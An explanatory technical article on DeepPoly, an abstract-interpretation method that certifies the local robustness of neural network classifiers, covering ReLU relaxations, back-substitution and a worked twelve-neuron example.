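# DeepPoly: certifying the local robustness of neural networks, before and after neurons are added in retraining

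## Local robustness and proof by over-approximation

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, introduced DeepPoly, a method for proving that a neural network gives the same label to every input in a small region around a chosen sample. The method computes bounds for every neuron that hold over the whole region. If the output bounds guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class, no input in the region can change the label. This guarantee applies only to one network with fixed weights. If engineers later add neurons and retrain the network, the old proof does not cover the new weights, though parts of it may still be useful.

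### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. In the networks discussed here, affine layers alternate with ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers. An affine layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, both fixed by training. A ReLU layer applies ReLU(v) = max(0, v) to each number, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

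*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. For the input (2, 3, 1), a neuron with weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1 computes 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the ReLU outputs 3. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0 computes −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are also affine layers, with the same weights repeated many times.

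The last affine layer produces one number per class, the output score (often called a "logit"). The class with the highest score is the label. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten output scores.

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network labels correctly, yet receives a different label. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering such inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues with the first systematic way of producing them. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, multiplies a particular noise pattern by a small number ε and adds the result to the image. Gehr and colleagues describe an undefended network that classified an image of a 0 as a 9 after this attack with ε = 0.3.

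Researchers responded with training methods intended to resist attacks. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that many of these defences failed against more advanced attacks. When one attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and only a proof covering every permitted change can rule that out.

### The property to prove

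Such a proof needs a precise statement of which changes count. The usual choice is the L-infinity ball around a sample x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

This set is the perturbation region. It is defined by the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. Each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most ε, independently of the others, so the region is a box with one dimension per pixel.

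The box suits faint changes spread over a whole image better than large changes concentrated in a small area. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of adding a small dot to an image of a handwritten 7 by changing pixels from black to white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this puts the new image at L-infinity distance 1 from the original. A box with ε = 1 would also contain the all-black and all-white images, which should not be labelled as a 7. Meng and colleagues note that a negligible ε may not reflect how robust the network is, while a very large one includes inputs that should receive another label.

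Write N(x′)ⱼ for the output score of class j on the input x′, and let k be the correct label of x. The network is locally robust at x if

N(x′)ₖ − N(x′)ⱼ > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every class j ≠ k.

The difference on the left is the margin of class k over class j. A digit classifier has nine margins to check for each sample. Proving robustness requires only a lower bound above zero for each margin, not its exact value. The property is called "local" because it concerns one sample and its surroundings, so each test image needs its own proof.

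The region contains too many inputs to check one by one. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to check, a number with 237 digits. With 64-bit numbers, each pixel can take far more values. Gehr and colleagues consider a perturbation that brightens only 84 pixels of an image of an 8, and they count more than 10^1154 possible images in this format.

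### Computing with descriptions of sets

A verifier can avoid enumerating inputs by running the network once on a description of the whole region. The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. Industry uses it for that purpose. Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

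The theory needs three things. An abstract element is a finite description of a set, such as "x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and x₂ between 1 and 3". Its concretization is the set of points that fit the description, here a rectangle containing infinitely many points. Each operation also has an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a description of the possible inputs into a description of the possible outputs.

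The transformer must never lose a real outcome. If a is a description, γ(a) the set it stands for, f the operation and f♯ its transformer, the requirement is

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

Applying f to any point that a covers must give a point in the set that the new description covers. That set is called an over-approximation because it may contain extra points that no real input produces, and usually does. If each transformer meets this requirement, a chain of them does too, so a designer can write one rule for affine layers and one for ReLU layers and apply them in turn through a network of any depth.

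Gehr and colleagues use four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), to show how over-approximation can make a proof fail. The operation sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂), and the claim to prove is that the first output never falls below −2. The claim is true, since the four points give −1, 1, −1 and 2. But the smallest box around the points allows any x₁ from 0 to 2 and any x₂ from 1 to 3, so the first output may be as low as 0 − 3 = −3. The proof fails because the box includes the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four points.

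### Sound, complete, and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Over-approximation gives soundness because if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the real outputs do too. It does not give completeness, as the four points show.

A sound but incomplete verifier therefore returns either "proved" or "unknown". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives a two-class example. If the first score lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, the second class wins for every input considered. If the second score lies between 0.15 and 0.4, the ranges overlap and the bounds don't show which class wins. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that "unknown" can mean either that the property is false or that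 the approximation was too coarse to prove it.

Incomplete methods are useful because complete ones, which generally produce a violating input when a property fails, can be too slow. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the case is fixed for every ReLU, the network is a linear function that standard solvers handle well, but n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Its solver postpones the choice between cases. It lets a tentative solution violate some ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs do not settle. This avoids much of the case splitting in practice, but not in the worst case.

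Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in a reasonable time, in which designers usually give up one to keep the other two. DeepPoly gives up completeness.

### Intervals and what they lose

Interval propagation is the simplest sound method. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To get the lower bound of an affine neuron, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of the corresponding input and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the input bounds. It applies a ReLU directly to both bounds. For example, if x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3], the neuron 2x₁ + x₂ gets the interval [2, 5], which a ReLU leaves unchanged. The method takes little more computation than two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

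Interval propagation can give loose bounds because it does not record when two terms depend on the same variable. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval propagation adds [−1, 1] for x to [−1, 1] for −x and gets [−2, 2].

This matters for robustness because the two scores in a margin depend on the same pixels. Suppose one score is x + 1 and the other is x, with x again between −1 and 1. The margin is exactly 1 for every input, so the classifier is robust. But the intervals for the scores are [0, 2] and [−1, 1], and subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound of −1 for the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. The same loss of precision can happen at every layer of a deep network, and it accumulates.

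The remedy is to record some of the dependencies between quantities. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. If x is the noise term e, then −x is −e, and their sum is exactly 0. In the four-point example, the zonotope that Gehr and colleagues use raises the lower bound on the first output from −3 to −2, just enough for the proof. A general convex polyhedron, which may use any set of linear inequalities, raises it to −1, the true minimum. But the number of inequalities can grow exponentially as the analysis moves through the layers, and Singh and colleagues consider general polyhedra infeasible in practice for networks with thousands of neurons.

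### The methods before DeepPoly

The first verifiers for neural networks were exact solvers that could handle only tiny networks. Urban and Miné trace them back to Pulina and Tacchella, whose first case study had a single hidden layer of three neurons. Reluplex reached networks with 300 ReLUs in 2017, though Weng and colleagues observe that it could take a few hours on a single data point. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues this work for convolutional networks. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks with AI2, which used existing general-purpose domains and did best with zonotopes. Later that year, Singh and colleagues introduced DeepZ, which kept the zonotopes but replaced the generic treatment of ReLU with a faster and tighter rule. Also in 2018, Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin, which encloses each ReLU whose input may take either sign between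 two parallel lines and so obtains linear bounds on the output scores. DeepPoly's inventors, Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev, judged that Reluplex was precise but confined to very small networks, AI2's domains were either too slow or too coarse, Fast-Lin did not handle convolutional networks, and DeepZ lost precision on larger perturbations. They presented DeepPoly to address these limitations at POPL, a conference on programming languages, in January 2019. It uses a restricted form of polyhedron, with one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and a plain interval for each neuron.

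## The bounds DeepPoly keeps for each neuron

DeepPoly treats a network as a list of simple assignments. It splits each hidden neuron into an affine step and a ReLU step, gives each step its own variable, and numbers the variables x₁, …, xₙ in the order the network computes them, starting with the inputs. From here on, "neuron" means any of these variables. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two outputs therefore has twelve neurons in this sense.

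### Four bounds per neuron

Each neuron xᵢ has two symbolic bounds, Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and two concrete bounds, lᵢ and uᵢ. A symbolic bound is a linear expression in earlier neurons,

v + w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁,

that lies below xᵢ (for Lᵢ) or above it (for Uᵢ). A concrete bound is a single number that lies below or above xᵢ over the whole perturbation region. Since a symbolic bound can refer only to earlier neurons, replacing neurons by their bounds always leads back towards the inputs and never in a circle.

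Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through a small example. The sample is (0.3, 0.4) and ε is 0.3, so x₁ lies in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. The symbolic bounds of an input neuron are these end points. The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂. DeepPoly uses an affine neuron's formula as both its lower and upper symbolic bounds, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₁ − x₂, which loses no precision. It gets the concrete bounds by back-substitution, which replaces neurons with their symbolic bounds until only the inputs remain. This gives [0.1, 1.3] for x₃ and [−0.7, 0.5] for x₄.

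The four bounds of all n neurons together form the abstract element a. In the 2019 definition by Singh and colleagues, it stands for the set

γ(a) = { (x₁, …, xₙ) : Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every i }.

The concrete bounds do not appear in this formula, but every transformer must preserve the invariant that each point of γ(a) satisfies lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. The box of concrete bounds therefore contains every point that the symbolic bounds allow. Storing [−0.6, 0.5] for x₄ would break the invariant, because x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.7 give x₄ = −0.7. Storing [−1, 1] would be allowed but less useful.

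The invariant saves work at each ReLU, where a verifier must know whether the input can be negative, positive or both. For general polyhedra, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* finds the input's range by linear programming, which uses a solver to minimise or maximise a linear expression under linear constraints. DeepPoly looks up the input's two stored numeric bounds instead, so its ReLU step takes constant time per neuron.

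Some later descriptions define the set differently, requiring each point to satisfy the concrete bounds as well as the symbolic ones. Examples are *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) and *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). As long as the invariant holds, both definitions give the same set, because the box defined by the concrete bounds already contains every point that satisfies the symbolic ones. They differ in one ReLU case, described below.

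An element has exactly 2n symbolic bounds, or 24 for the twelve-neuron network. A general polyhedron can have any number of inequalities, and each need not be a bound on one particular neuron. In the example, let x₅ and x₆ be the ReLU outputs for x₃ and x₄. Their sum never exceeds 1.3, so a general polyhedron could include the inequality x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1.3. DeepPoly could express the same fact as x₆ ≤ 1.3 − x₅, but only by replacing the upper bound it already has for x₆.

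### The three ReLU cases

Take a ReLU neuron y = max(0, x) whose input x has concrete bounds l and u.

If u ≤ 0, the input is never positive and the ReLU is always off. DeepPoly sets all four bounds of y to 0.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and y equals x. Both symbolic bounds become x, and y keeps the concrete bounds l and u. This happens to x₅ in the example, since x₃ is never below 0.1. Neither of these two cases loses precision.

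If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u), and no single linear expression matches it. The upper symbolic bound is the straight line joining the two ends:

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For x₆, with l = −0.7 and u = 0.5, this gives x₆ ≤ (5/12)x₄ + 3.5/12. At x₄ = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper bound is about 0.29.

From below, both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are true. Together with the upper line they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the tightest convex shape around the graph. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line, however. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound, so the candidates are

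y ≥ λx, with λ between 0 and 1.

DeepPoly considers λ = 0 and λ = 1 and takes whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines.

### Choosing the lower line by area

The area is easy to work out. At x = l the upper line is at 0 and the lower line at λl, so the vertical gap is −λl. At x = u the gap is u − λu. Both edges are straight, so the area is the width u − l times the average of the two gaps:

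A(λ) = (u − l)/2 · (u − λ(u + l)).

The area is u(u − l)/2 with λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with λ = 1. DeepPoly chooses the smaller area, so the lower line is flat (λ = 0) when the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it (u ≤ −l). Otherwise, λ = 1.

The 2019 paper compared only these two slopes. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, proved that no slope in between gives a smaller area. A(λ) changes linearly with λ, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. If u = −l, every slope gives the same area.

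For x₆, the rule gives λ = 0. The table compares this choice with other ways of enclosing the same ReLU, including the two parallel lines that Fast-Lin and DeepZ use.

| Enclosure | Lower edge | Area | Area for l = −0.7, u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, with upper edge u | 0 | u(u − l) | 0.60 |
| DeepPoly with λ = 1 | x | −l(u − l)/2 | 0.42 |
| Two parallel lines | ux/(u − l) | −lu | 0.35 |
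| DeepPoly with λ = 0 | 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 0.30 |
| Triangle | 0 and x | −lu/2 | 0.175 |

The parallel lines correspond to λ = u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1, so DeepPoly's choice never has a larger area than they do. Two months before DeepPoly appeared at POPL, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) published the same rule in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, except that their method, CROWN, uses λ = 1 when u = −l. Their experiments suggest that the choice of slope matters. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, CROWN certified an average L-infinity distance of 0.00169, against 0.00134 for Fast-Lin.

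Area is only a heuristic, because it depends on one neuron's input range and not on the weights that later layers apply to the neuron's output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example with smooth activation functions in which bounding lines that enclose a smaller area produce an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which includes zero and so neither proves nor disproves robustness. According to Singh, Laurel and colleagues, no sound ReLU transformer for this domain is the most precise in every case, and later verifiers choose λ by optimisation instead.

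### The concrete bounds of an unstable neuron

DeepPoly sets the concrete upper bound of an unstable neuron to u and the lower bound to λl. The lower bound is 0 when λ = 0. When λ = 1 it is l, which is negative even though a ReLU's output never is.

Suppose the input range is [−0.5, 0.7]. The rule gives λ = 1, so the symbolic bounds are x ≤ y ≤ 0.7(x + 0.5)/1.2. At x = −0.5 they allow any y from −0.5 to 0. If DeepPoly stored 0 as the concrete lower bound, the box would not enclose the set defined by the symbolic bounds, which would break the invariant.

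The problem would appear if another ReLU, z = max(0, y), followed directly. With a lower bound of 0 for y, DeepPoly would treat this ReLU as always on and record z = y. But γ(a) contains a point with y = −0.5, for which the ReLU gives z = 0. The new element would not include that outcome, so the transformer would be unsound. The soundness proof handles one assignment at a time and covers every point in the set, so this point matters even though no real input produces y = −0.5.

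Under the definition in which the concrete bounds also restrict the set, a lower bound of 0 is sound. It removes the points with negative y, leaving the full triangle. Singh, Laurel and colleagues point out that back-substitution cannot benefit from this added precision. Back-substitution replaces y by its symbolic bound, here x, and does not use the fact that y ≥ 0.

### Why the ReLU transformer is sound

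The proof rests on a short lemma, Lemma 4.1 of the 2019 paper. If l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, then

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

When x is negative, max(0, x) is 0. The left side is at most 0, and the right side is at least 0 because x ≥ l. When x is zero or positive, max(0, x) is x. The left inequality holds because λ ≤ 1. Multiplying the right inequality by u − l gives x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l), which simplifies to −lx ≤ −lu. Since −l is positive, this is equivalent to x ≤ u, which holds because u is an upper bound on x.

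Soundness follows from the lemma. For any point in γ(a), the ReLU's input x lies between l and u by the invariant, so the lemma applies and the output satisfies both new symbolic bounds. The bounds of all earlier neurons don't change, so the point extended with this output belongs to the new set.

The invariant also holds, because any y that satisfies the new symbolic bounds is at least λx ≥ λl and at most u(x − l)/(u − l) ≤ u.

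Each new activation function needs a proof of this kind, and researchers long wrote these proofs by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues automated the check with a tool, ProveSound, using DeepPoly as their running example. A user writes the transformers in a small language, ConstraintFlow, and the tool translates the soundness condition into formulas for a standard logic solver. The check uses a symbolic stand-in for the parts of any network to which a transformer could apply, so it does not assume a particular network.

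Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write the transformers. One of their examples is HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They found no DeepPoly transformer for it in the literature that was sound for all inputs. In their system, a language model proposes candidates, and ProveSound either proves one sound or returns a counterexample. A score of how far the best candidate is from being sound then guides the next attempt. With this system, Llama4-Maverick, an open model, produced a sound transformer for HardSigmoid. The language model does not need to be trusted, because ProveSound checks the final transformer.

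### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower line

The triangle has a smaller area than either of DeepPoly's shapes, and storing one more inequality per neuron would take little memory. However, the extra inequality causes problems when a later affine neuron uses several ReLU outputs.

Let p = max(0, s) and q = max(0, t) be two unstable neurons, and suppose the next layer computes p + q. If p has lower bounds 0 and s, and q has lower bounds 0 and t, substitution gives four lower bounds for the sum: 0, s, t and s + t. None is redundant, because each is the largest for some combination of signs of s and t. A sum over k unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2^k lower bounds. For k = 20 this is 1,048,576 bounds, and a layer in a practical network may have hundreds of unstable neurons.

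Upper bounds would multiply too. An upper bound for −p requires a lower bound for p, so k unstable neurons with negative weights would give 2^k upper bounds. Substituting back through another layer of unstable neurons would multiply that number again.

Because each neuron has only one lower and one upper line, every substitution turns an expression into a single new expression. This restriction enlarges the area between the bounds, which for x₆ is 0.30 instead of 0.175. Chen and colleagues accepted the same restriction, for the same reason, when they adapted the approach to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

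### Sigmoid and tanh

DeepPoly also handles two smooth activation functions, the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, steepest at x = 0 and flattening on either side. Let g be either function and g′ its slope. Since g always rises, the concrete bounds of the output are g(l) and g(u).

The symbolic bounds use two slopes. The chord slope is that of the line joining the two ends of the curve,

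λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l),

and the smaller end slope is λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)). The lower line starts at the left end of the curve and the upper line finishes at the right end:

- Lower line: g(l) + λ(x − l) if l > 0, and g(l) + λ′(x − l) otherwise.
- Upper line: g(u) + λ(x − u) if u ≤ 0, and g(u) + λ′(x − u) otherwise.

If l = u, both bounds are the constant g(l).

To the right of zero the curve bends downwards, so its chord lies below it and can serve as the lower line. To the left of zero the curve bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and can serve as the upper line. In the remaining cases the chord might cross the curve, so DeepPoly uses a line with slope λ′ instead. The curve's slope is greatest at zero and decreases on both sides, so its minimum over [l, u] is λ′, the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. The curve therefore rises at least as fast as the line, which stays below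 the curve if they meet at the left end and above it if they meet at the right end.

Take the sigmoid on [−1, 2]. Its end values are about 0.269 and 0.881, and its end slopes about 0.197 and 0.105. The range includes zero, so both lines use the slope 0.105:

0.269 + 0.105(x + 1) ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.881 + 0.105(x − 2).

At x = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, the bounds are 0.374 and 0.671. For tanh on [1, 2], the lower line is the chord, with slope 0.202, and the upper line has slope 0.071. At x = 1.5, where tanh is 0.905, these lines give bounds of 0.863 and 0.929.

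For a range that includes zero, CROWN instead uses an upper line that passes through the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point to the right of zero. CROWN finds this point by binary search, which DeepPoly's rule avoids. On [−1, 2], CROWN's line is at about 0.505 when x = 0, much closer to the sigmoid than DeepPoly's 0.671. At x = 2, however, CROWN's line is at about 0.976, while DeepPoly's meets the curve at 0.881.

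### Max-pooling

A max-pool neuron outputs the largest of several inputs, typically neighbouring values in a convolutional network. If one input's concrete lower bound is above the concrete upper bounds of all the others, that input is always the largest. DeepPoly then sets the output equal to it without losing precision.

Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest concrete lower bound as the symbolic lower bound, since a maximum is never smaller than any of its inputs. The upper bound is a constant, the largest concrete upper bound among the inputs.

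Suppose a pool covers four neurons p, q, r and s with the ranges [0, 2], [1, 3], [0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 0.8]. Neuron q has the largest lower bound, so DeepPoly records q ≤ y ≤ 3 for the output y, with concrete bounds 1 and 3. If the range of q were [2.5, 3], q would always be the largest, and DeepPoly would record y = q.

The constant upper bound ignores how the output depends on the inputs. When q = 1, no input can make y exceed 2, yet the bound still allows y = 3. The sloping bound y ≤ 1.5 + 0.5q also holds throughout and would be better here, since it gives 2 at q = 1 and 3 at q = 3.

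Later papers on max-pooling criticize this weakness. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) describes DeepPoly's max-pool bound as loose and names two alternatives. CNN-Cert, developed in parallel with DeepPoly, uses a sloping plane, and 3DCertify computes tighter bounds than DeepPoly and also works on three-dimensional point clouds. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls the robustness bounds that DeepPoly certifies very loose. Both papers propose replacements for DeepPoly's method, so their comparisons may be biased, but the example above supports their criticism of the constant upper bound.

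## Computing the bounds by back-substitution

The rules for ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling all need numeric ranges for their inputs, which usually come from an affine layer. If the ranges are loose, more ReLUs count as unstable, and the two lines around each unstable ReLU enclose a larger area. Most of DeepPoly's computation therefore goes into finding concrete bounds for affine neurons.

### The affine transformer

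Suppose the network computes xᵢ = v + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where v is the bias and the sum runs over earlier neurons. As in the earlier example, DeepPoly uses this formula as both Lᵢ and Uᵢ, so the step is exact.

The concrete bounds take more work. To find lᵢ, DeepPoly starts with the expression b₁ = Lᵢ and rewrites it repeatedly. If the current expression is

bₛ = c + Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ,

the next one is

bₛ₊₁ = c + Σⱼ ( max(0, aⱼ)·Lⱼ + min(0, aⱼ)·Uⱼ ).

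For the lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower symbolic bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper symbolic bound. This is because an expression such as p − q is smallest when p is small and q is large. For the upper bound uᵢ, DeepPoly starts with Uᵢ and swaps Lⱼ and Uⱼ.

The symbolic bounds of an input neuron are constants, so once an expression contains only input neurons, one more substitution reduces it to a single number, which DeepPoly stores as the concrete bound.

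### Why the process ends and is sound

Lⱼ and Uⱼ contain only neurons numbered below j, so each substitution lowers the highest index in the expression, and the process for xᵢ ends after at most i − 1 substitutions. In a layered network it ends much sooner, because each substitution replaces all the neurons in a layer.

Soundness follows by induction. The induction hypothesis is that bₛ ≤ xᵢ at every point of γ(a), which holds for s = 1 because b₁ is Lᵢ. If aⱼ is positive, Lⱼ ≤ xⱼ gives aⱼLⱼ ≤ aⱼxⱼ. If aⱼ is negative, multiplying xⱼ ≤ Uⱼ by aⱼ reverses the inequality, so aⱼUⱼ ≤ aⱼxⱼ. Adding these inequalities gives bₛ₊₁ ≤ bₛ ≤ xᵢ, so the final number is at most xᵢ at every point of γ(a). The ReLU rule relies on this invariant. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, uses a similar induction over a network's operations to prove soundness for the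 whole network.

Substitution can improve the final numerical bound, although it can only lower the expression at any given point (bₛ₊₁ ≤ bₛ). To turn the expression into a number, DeepPoly assumes the worst value of each remaining neuron separately, including combinations that cannot occur together. Expressions written in terms of earlier neurons share more terms, which can cancel before DeepPoly computes the number.

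### A twelve-neuron example

Singh and colleagues (2019) work through a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first affine layer is the same as in the earlier example, but the input region is larger. The table lists every later neuron and also gives, for comparison, the ranges from interval propagation and the true ranges, which are easy to work out for a network this small.

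| Neuron | Formula | Symbolic bounds | DeepPoly | Intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | the formula | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | the formula | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | max(0, x₃) | 0 and 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | max(0, x₄) | 0 and 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | the formula | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
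| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | the formula | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | max(0, x₇) | x₇ and x₇ | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₀ | max(0, x₈) | 0 and 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | the formula | [1, 5.5] | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | the formula | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

The ReLUs for x₅ and x₆ are both unstable, with u = −l, so DeepPoly uses the flat lower line. The first gain over intervals comes at x₇. Both of its coefficients are positive, so its upper bound uses the upper bounds of x₅ and x₆:

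x₇ = x₅ + x₆
≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2
= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2
= x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel. Interval propagation adds the separate maxima of x₅ and x₆ and gets 4, although the two neurons cannot both reach 2, since x₅ does so only when x₂ = 1 and x₆ only when x₂ = −1. For the lower bound, DeepPoly replaces both neurons with 0 and gets 0.

The formula for x₈ has a negative coefficient. The lower bound therefore uses the lower bound of x₅ and the upper bound of x₆:

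x₈ ≥ 0 − (0.5x₄ + 1) = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2.

The upper bound reverses the choice:

x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 − 0 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 2.

Since x₇ is never negative, its ReLU is always on and x₉ equals x₇. The range of x₈ includes both signs, so x₁₀ needs an approximation. For the upper bound of the first output score, DeepPoly then computes

x₁₁ ≤ x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2
= 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2
≤ 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4
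= x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The lower bound is 1. The same procedure puts the second score, x₁₂, between 0 and 2.

### Margins as single expressions

The network gives every input the first label if x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂. Their ranges, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so they do not prove this. Subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 5.5 for the margin, x₁₁ − x₁₂. A margin of −1 would require x₁₀ to be 0 in the first score and 2 in the second, but x₁₀ has the same value in both.

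DeepPoly avoids this by treating the margin as one more affine neuron, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and applying back-substitution to it:

x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

The uncertain neuron x₁₀ drops out of the expression. Substituting back to the inputs gives a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of x₁ + 3, which is at most 4. The margin lies between 1 and 4, so the network is robust on this region.

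With r classes, DeepPoly adds r − 1 such neurons and reports robustness only if all their lower bounds are positive.

The analysis must bound each margin between two scores as a single expression, because bounding the scores separately ignores their dependence on the same neurons. Zhang and colleagues mention the same improvement for CROWN in a footnote. They subtract one row of the last weight matrix from another before computing the bound, as Weng and colleagues had done for Fast-Lin. Luna, the tool LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, does this for general linear conditions on the outputs by appending them to the network as an extra affine layer.

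In the twelve-neuron network, even interval propagation can prove the label after this subtraction, because x₉ is in [0, 4] and so x₉ + 1 is in [1, 5]. The example is unusually easy because the dependence that matters is in the last layer. When two scores share neurons further back, interval propagation cannot account for the cancellation, but back-substitution may.

A similar problem arises in residual networks, where skip connections carry values past one or more layers. Let p = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], let q = 2p, and let r = q − p. Then r equals p and is never negative. But the rule above replaces q and p at the same time, which turns r into 2p − (0.5x + 0.5). It then replaces the remaining p with 0 and gives a lower bound of −1. Replacing q first gives 2p − p = p, and the lower bound is 0.

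The order of substitution therefore affects precision, as Singh, Sarita and colleagues point out. Their language, ConstraintFlow, lets the user specify the order. Luna replaces a neuron only after collecting the coefficients from every later neuron that uses it. The order does not affect precision in a purely layered network, because all neurons in an expression belong to the same layer.

### The matrix form

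An implementation can bound all neurons of a layer together. Let z be the vector of values in some earlier layer, and write the current lower bounds as Az + c, with one row of A for each neuron under analysis. If z comes from an affine layer, z = Wy + b, substitution gives the new coefficients and constants

A′ = AW and c′ = c + Ab.

If z comes from a ReLU layer, z = max(0, h), let λ contain the slopes of the lower lines, and let s and t contain the slopes and constants of the upper lines. For an unstable neuron, s = u/(u − l) and t = −lu/(u − l). A ReLU that is always on has λ = s = 1 and t = 0, and one that is always off has zeros throughout. Split A into its positive entries A⁺ and its negative entries A⁻, with zeros elsewhere. Then

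A′ = A⁺ diag(λ) + A⁻ diag(s) and c′ = c + A⁻t,

where diag(λ) is the matrix with the entries of λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The upper bounds need a second matrix, for which A⁺ and A⁻ change places.

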